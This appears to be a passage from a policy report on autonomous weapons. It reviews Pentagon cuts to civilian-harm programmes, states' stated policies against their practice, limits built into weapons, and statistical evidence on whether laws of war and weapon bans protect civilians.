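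In March 2025 the Pentagon told staff working on preventing civilian harm that it would close their offices, threatening more than 160 jobs (Ismay and Khan, in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had long complained that rules and military lawyers restricted soldiers too much. His senior officers disagreed with the cuts, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Rose told NPR that every commander in an internal poll had opposed the cuts, and that the commanders said the programme helped them do their jobs.

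In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to keep the programme's main centre. A year later the Pentagon's inspector general found that meetings had stopped, staff had left and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The department might therefore be failing to follow a policy that federal law requires. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, didn't believe this (Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026)). After the Democrats' victory in November, Smith is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

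Just Security notes concerns that the inspector general is too close to the Trump administration. If so, the report is more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former official of the centre called the report a "whitewash" and that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm. Without such records, an army can't easily learn which of its weapons or methods kill the most civilians.

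The Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of the remaining staff (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). One defence official described Maven as a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Software can help specialists check more targets, but Minab is evidence against using it to replace them, since Maven's output included the school as a recommended target.

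By the end of August 2026 about two dozen specialists were left. Officials had proposed raising the number to about 70, but Hegseth hadn't yet approved the plan. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any such specialists of its own.

### Policy and practice in other countries

Governments' public positions on human control can differ a good deal from what their armies do. The table compares the two for five countries.

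| Country | Stated policy | Known or reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| China | In 2022 it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined very narrowly | No recent war in which outsiders could observe its practice |
| Russia | Each state should choose its own form of human control | Piloted attacks on civilians around Kherson; tests over Zaporizhzhia of drones that choose their own targets |
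| Israel | Analysts must independently verify every target | An intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target |
| Ukraine | A person decides whether to attack, even when software guides the drone's final approach | A drone maker described a 2024 test in which drones attacked without any link to an operator |
| United Kingdom | In 2022 it said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop them | Reportedly considering letting AI choose targets |

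China's definition seems to cover a weapon only if it is lethal, works without any human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and changes its own behaviour by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon. A ban based on this definition would not cover a drone that hunts people but has an off switch, so China could support the ban and still develop most of the weapons that worry campaigners.

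The British entry is the least certain. The Russian news item *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, from 72news.ru, mentions in one line a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. That is thin evidence of a change in policy. Britain's 2022 position also gave it some flexibility, because it required human involvement appropriate to the context rather than a person's approval of each target.

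Russia's stated policy is so loose that almost any practice would comply with it. Ukrainian intelligence has described another Russian drone, the V2U, as autonomous. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Just Security reports that it can find, select and attack targets where jamming cuts off its operator. Ukraine's policy is stricter, and most of its drones may well follow it, but the test in 2024 shows that an army under pressure will make exceptions.

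The United States has a smaller known gap between policy and practice, at least for weapons. Just Security found no reports that the country has deployed autonomous weapons for attack, but the Pentagon has not denied deploying them. One US project, Whiplash, aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

### Limits built into the weapon

Engineers can build some rules into the weapon itself, so that the rules apply even if its operator is tired or out of contact. The table lists eight such limits.

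| Limit | Harm it can prevent | What it assumes | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted area | Attacks outside the planned zone | The weapon knows where it is, and the zone has few civilians | Works if navigation still does |
| Time limit | Attacks after soldiers leave or civilians arrive | Little changes before the time runs out | Works |
| Restricted target types | Attacks on people, cars and other excluded types | Software recognises the permitted types, and civilians don't use them | Works |
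| No-strike list | Attacks on known hospitals, schools and shelters | The list is complete, current and loaded | Works, but nobody can add a new site |
| Human approval | Attacks on wrongly identified targets | The person has time, information and freedom to refuse | Fails unless the weapon holds fire |
| Abort | Attacks that someone realises are wrong after launch | Someone is watching, and the order arrives in time | Fails unless the weapon breaks off by itself |
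| Software that checks rules before firing | Attacks that break rules a programmer can express | Sensors can detect the facts that matter | Works |
| Records | Repeated errors and concealed crimes | The records survive, and investigators can read them | Works if the weapon stores them and someone recovers it |

Rules on mines are a precedent for building time limits into weapons. Under the CCW's 1996 rules, when aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that disables them, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Governments can therefore agree on a numerical limit, and engineers can test whether a weapon meets it. A drone's limit could be much shorter, since its battery or fuel lasts for hours at most.

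A restricted area is only as reliable as the weapon's navigation, and armies often jam satellite signals as well as radio links. The directive seems right to require that a weapon stop or request input from an operator if it can't stay within its limits. If the link is down, the weapon can't reach an operator, so it has to stop.

For restricted target types, testing protects people only if someone fixes the errors it reveals, which didn't fully happen before the 2003 Patriot accidents.

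No-strike lists protect buildings better than people, who move, and they work only if they reach those who need them. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, although the hospital was on the US no-strike list. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and an electronics failure on the aircraft kept them from receiving updates. A weapon that could not launch without the current list could prevent that kind of error. It would not have protected the school in Minab, which the main targeting database still listed as a military site.

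Human approval has the weakest experimental support of the eight, even when the link works, because tests of automation bias suggest that reviewers often defer to the machine. Approval is more useful if reviewers have time to study the evidence and see it before the machine's recommendation.

With an abort function, the harder choice is what the weapon should do when it loses contact. Breaking off the attack is safer for civilians, but it lets anyone with a jammer defeat the weapon, so armies have a strong reason to let it continue. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could keep pursuing a target an operator had chosen even after the link failed. Other drones, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, have no radio link, so nobody can call them off.

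Software that checks strikes against rules, such as Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", works best when the rules depend on measurable facts. It can check whether a target is inside the permitted area, on the no-strike list or too close to people, but not whether the expected deaths are excessive. It can also miss civilians. If it detects 95% of the civilians near targets, and each of 100 proposed strikes would kill one civilian, about five of those strikes would still go ahead.

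Records of an attack can help an army prevent another one if it looks for the cause. The directive requires technologies that the relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to show the audit results to outside investigators.

Several limits together can prevent more errors than one, if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose faulty software would cause 100 wrong strikes in a campaign. Restricting the weapons to a set area prevents 60 of them, and operators abort half of the rest, which leaves 20. But if jamming disables both the navigation that keeps the weapons in that area and the radio link that operators use to abort, and the weapons keep attacking, all 100 strikes go ahead.

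### A commander who intends to kill civilians

Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes deliberate use against civilians as the gravest danger of autonomous weapons. Most built-in limits offer little protection against this, because the commander sets them. A commander who wants to kill the people of a town can set the town as the permitted area and people as the permitted target, and the weapon could then kill them without breaching its limits.

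A limit can stop such a commander only if someone else controls it. American nuclear weapons have electronic locks that need a code from higher authority, so an officer can't use them alone. An army could similarly let only a central office change which types of target its drones may attack, and require that office to approve any target profile that includes people. Directive 3000.09 sets a weaker limit by requiring commanders to get senior approval before they modify a weapon to work autonomously outside the exempt categories. Records could also deter a commander if the weapon automatically sent copies to investigators outside the unit, though it could send them only once the drone or its launch station was back in contact.

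These measures could stop an officer who disobeys the government, but not a government that wants the civilians dead. UN investigators concluded that the attacks around Kherson were part of a coordinated policy, so a lock controlled by the Russian high command would probably have made no difference. Requiring human approval might still help, unless the government chose only people who wouldn't refuse.

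A lock held outside the government, for example by the company that supplies the software, could in theory prevent even a massacre ordered by the government. NSPM-11 rules this out for American forces by requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system they depend on. The requirement is reasonable from a military point of view, since a company could misuse the lock during a war and hackers could try to take control of it.

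## Whether wartime norms have protected civilians

Limits built into a weapon can't restrain a government that controls those limits, so civilians also depend on governments following wartime rules, which are hard to enforce. Two statistical studies of twentieth-century wars examined whether governments follow such rules, and their findings at first seem to conflict.

### Do treaties reduce killing?

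Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied the intentional killing of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Each of their 148 cases is a state or coalition at war. They estimated how many civilians it killed and recorded whether the warring sides had ratified the main Hague and Geneva treaties. They used regression to estimate the effect of ratification on these killings while holding other factors constant, including military strategy, war aims, type of government and the length of the war.

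Valentino and colleagues found no evidence that members of the treaties killed fewer civilians than other states, even when the members were democracies or when both sides had joined. Leaving out the two world wars did not change the results. Strategy mattered much more. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, and in campaigns against guerrillas. They conclude that governments target civilians when they expect this to make the enemy surrender sooner or to damage its war economy.

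The political scientist James Morrow reached a more hopeful conclusion in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He argued that treaties work mainly through reciprocity, meaning that each side complies because it expects the other to respond in kind. He and his researchers rated how each state treated each of its enemies in wars between states from 1900 to 1991. The ratings covered nine subjects, including prisoners, chemical weapons, aerial bombing and civilians, and reflected how serious and how frequent the violations were. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of a later book by Morrow, reported 947 ratings based on historical evidence. Of these, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

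Morrow analysed the ratings with ordered probit, a form of regression for ranked categories. Ratification by only one side had little effect, except that democracies complied better with treaties they had ratified. When both sides had ratified, each responded to the other's violations between 28% and 162% more strongly than in other cases. If the enemy's conduct fell from full compliance to noncompliance, a state's own conduct fell by about one of the four levels. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because no treaty covered aerial bombing and democracies carried out most of the major bombing campaigns.

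The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Valentino and colleagues counted only civilian deaths, and of all the rules Morrow compared, states complied least with those protecting civilians. His more hopeful results combine those rules with others that states keep better. Joint ratification can also deter some violations but make retaliation stronger when deterrence fails, so the average number of deaths might hardly change.

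Valentino and colleagues may also have found no effect because they held strategy constant. The political scientist Simmons points out that this could hide an effect of the treaties, because a treaty might influence which strategy a government chooses. Suppose ten treaty members and ten other states go to war, and each state kills 10,000 civilians if it lays a siege and 1,000 if it uses any other strategy. If three of the members and six of the others lay sieges, the members kill 37,000 civilians and the others kill 64,000. But comparing only states with the same strategy would show no difference between members and others. Nobody has shown, however, that the treaties do steer governments away from sieges.

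Even if Morrow is right about reciprocity, it is a poor way to protect civilians. Retaliating in kind for the killing of civilians means killing the enemy's civilians, which Additional Protocol I forbids. Retaliation also tends to come fast. In Morrow's data, a side that suffered a first violation had about a five-in-six chance of committing one itself within five days. The risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war, so governments need to decide before the fighting begins what their autonomous weapons may attack.

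Pressure can also come from countries outside the war. Appel and Prorok (2018) studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that states killed fewer civilians when most of their allies and trading partners had ratified treaties against targeting them. Appel and Prorok attribute this to fear of punishment by those partners. Such punishment is a more promising form of enforcement than reprisal, because a trade embargo doesn't require anyone to kill civilians. But governments that care about civilians may also choose allies that do, which would produce the same pattern without any fear of punishment.

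In *Gaming the Laws of War*, the legal scholar Adam Chilton doubts that Morrow's results will apply as well to future wars. He notes that wars within countries are now more common than the wars between states that Morrow studied. Almost every state has also ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification is no longer much evidence of what a government intends. Ratifying a new treaty could be better evidence, but only if other states don't pressure reluctant governments into joining. On this view, a treaty on autonomous weapons could be useful even without Russia or the United States, because its members would know which states they could expect to comply.

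### What restrains soldiers, and what could restrain a machine

Treaties affect wars through the conduct of the people who fight them. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) summarises two years of research for the ICRC on eight armed forces and groups. For the part on national armies, Andrew Bell studied 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers, partly by asking them about hypothetical situations.

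In forces with a clear chain of command, soldiers showed more restraint when their commanders had built the laws of war into doctrine, training and discipline. The intensity of the training and the teaching methods also mattered. In 2004 the ICRC's researchers recommended teaching the laws of war as a legal matter rather than a moral one. Terry and McQuinn reversed that advice because soldiers who also accept the values behind a rule are more likely to follow it.

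In a survey described by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, officers presented with one imagined situation were most likely to say they would hold back when they had both a legal assessment and their unit's opinion. Enlisted soldiers were less responsive to this combination. Respondents might behave worse under fire than their answers suggest.

Only some of these influences can act on a machine. Engineers can write a rule into a weapon's software, and testers can put the weapon under stress, as an army does with recruits. But concern for comrades' good opinion and fear of a court martial can influence only the people who choose the weapon's target profile, test it and activate it.

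Many of these people work far from the victims. Terry and McQuinn warn that distance makes it easier to dehumanise an enemy, and they see the use of drones, autonomous weapons and proxy forces partly as an attempt by states to dilute responsibility. If an army replaces infantry with autonomous weapons, its legal training could lose much of its benefit even if it continues in full, because programmers who never received that training might make the important choices.

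### The record of four weapon bans

General rules about civilians leave a lot to judgement. Bans on particular weapons are more specific, and four of them offer a comparison for rules on autonomous weapons.

| Weapon and ban | Use before the ban | Use since | Known casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (use banned in 1925, possession in 1993) | Most of the main armies in the First World War | Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Iraq against Iranians and Kurds, Syria in its civil war | About 90,000 deaths in the First World War; thousands in Iraq's attacks in the 1980s; fewer since |
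| Blinding lasers (1995) | None confirmed in battle, though China was offering one for sale | None confirmed in battle | No confirmed battlefield victims before or since |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Widespread | Russia, Myanmar and other non-members; Ukraine, which is a member | About 9,000 killed or injured in 1999, 3,500 in 2013 and 6,929 in 2025, including victims of other explosive remnants |
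| Cluster munitions (2008) | The United States in south-east Asia, Israel in Lebanon, and many others | Syria, Russia, Ukraine and other non-members | At least 1,172 killed or injured in 2022 and 314 in 2024 |

States followed the rules on chemical weapons better than those on any other subject Morrow compared. His explanation is that any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian, but soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders supply it. A gas attack is therefore almost always a decision by the authorities, and the enemy knows whom to blame. Masks also made gas less useful against a prepared army. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies both had large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, probably in part because each feared retaliation.

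The worst violations since 1925 were mostly against people who could not retaliate in kind, including Ethiopians, Chinese soldiers and civilians, Kurds, and Syrians in rebel-held towns. The threat of retaliation therefore protected strong countries better than weak ones. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention added inspectors, who by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but hid part of its programme and continued its attacks, so even strict inspections can fail when a government lies.

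Blinding lasers were much easier to give up. The CCW's 1995 protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their laser range-finders and devices that dazzle people temporarily. The ban is a useful precedent because governments agreed to it before the weapons were in wide use, but it is weaker evidence of restraint because armies lost little by complying.

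The mine ban required more of its members, who have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but the treaty doesn't account for the whole decline, because the number also depends on which wars are being fought and how well researchers count the victims. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) also includes people hurt by cluster munition remnants and other unexploded weapons.

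Casualties have risen again since then. The 2025 total was the highest since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and civilians made up 84% of those killed or injured. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where many were people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. These two countries account for half of the world total, and neither belongs to the treaty. This fits the view that the ban protects people where governments accept it, but both countries have also had long civil wars, which would have produced many casualties anyway.

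The Mine Ban Treaty is now losing members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028 (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Lebanon joined during the same period, and the treaty now has 162 members.

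Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations under the treaty until the end of the war. An expert at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) explained that a country at peace may withdraw, but that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and so doesn't allow a member to suspend it during a war. Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including some that it 3D-prints and drops from drones. Russia, which never joined, has used mines extensively in Ukraine throughout the invasion, causing thousands of casualties, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Ukraine's reasons are easy to understand, but if members could suspend the ban when invaded, it would not apply in the wars where they most want to use mines.

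Nobody has documented a member of the cluster munitions treaty using these weapons since the ban took effect in 2010, and members have destroyed their declared stockpiles. Non-members have used them heavily, and in 2023 the United States, which never joined, began supplying them to Ukraine. In March 2025 Lithuania left this treaty too, becoming the first country to leave it.

### Do states ban only weapons they don't need?

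The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, whom Morrow quotes, argue that international law results from states' self-interest and does not restrain it. The four bans give this view considerable support. The most successful ban required armies to give up the least. Russia, China and the United States wanted to keep mines and cluster munitions and never joined the bans on them, and five countries left the mine ban once they decided they needed mines.

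But the withdrawals also count against the strongest version of the argument. If mines had been useless to Finland, it would have had no reason to leave the treaty. Yet Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines despite its long border with Russia, so it gave up a weapon its army valued, at least while the threat seemed tolerable. The decision also had lasting effects, because a country that has destroyed its mines can't lay any until more are made.

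Some evidence suggests that norms influence even those who never sign the relevant treaties. The United States refused to join the mine ban but used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Rebel groups can't join treaties, yet Levy and colleagues cite several studies that found rebels who want international legitimacy attack civilians less. Fazal (2017), in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War*, gives the example of Kurdish fighters in Syria, who publicly condemned Islamic State's attacks on civilians while receiving Western support.

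This kind of restraint is real but fragile. Levy and colleagues also cite evidence that rebels commit more abuses when foreign sponsors supply them, because they depend less on local people. The Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on mines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports a finding by the campaign against landmines that US forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran the following March. The mine ban doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, so even a member could lawfully have used them in some circumstances. But a government can change its own policy faster than it can withdraw from a treaty, and leaving the mine ban takes at least six months.

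### How autonomous weapons compare

Jamming gives autonomous weapons high and rising military value, which makes them more like mines than blinding lasers in this respect. Even a ban limited to weapons that target people could considerably weaken an army in a war like Ukraine's, where much of the time drones are used to hunt small groups of soldiers on foot.

When violations are hard to prove, it is harder to build a stigma against a weapon as well as to enforce rules on it. Campaigners against mines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost a leg to one, but a survivor of a drone attack may not know how the drone selected its target. Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons, but they are mostly concerned about what these weapons might do in future.

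Uncertainty about violations could also cause new ones. Morrow argues that reciprocity requires rules clear enough for each side to tell a deliberate violation from an accident. An army that wrongly believes the enemy has released drones that hunt people might release its own. If both armies had similar drones and could check what the other was using, a ban on targeting people might hold, because each would protect its own soldiers by complying. The ban would be less likely to hold when an army attacks civilians whose side has no comparable weapons, as in most chemical attacks since 1925.

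Governments could do more to create central control than any of the other conditions. If only a central office can add people to a drone's list of targets, control over the drone becomes more like control over poison gas, and commanders will find it harder to blame a rogue unit for a violation. But the worst violations in Morrow's data were usually state policy, which central control would not prevent.

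Earlier bans have largely held even on some weapons that are easy to make. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, yet few armies have used it as a weapon since the First World War. But a state could abandon a ban on autonomous weapons faster than a ban on chemical weapons or mines. Finland will need until 2028 to start producing mines again, while a state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons, or secretly broke it, might only have to update the software on drones it already owned.
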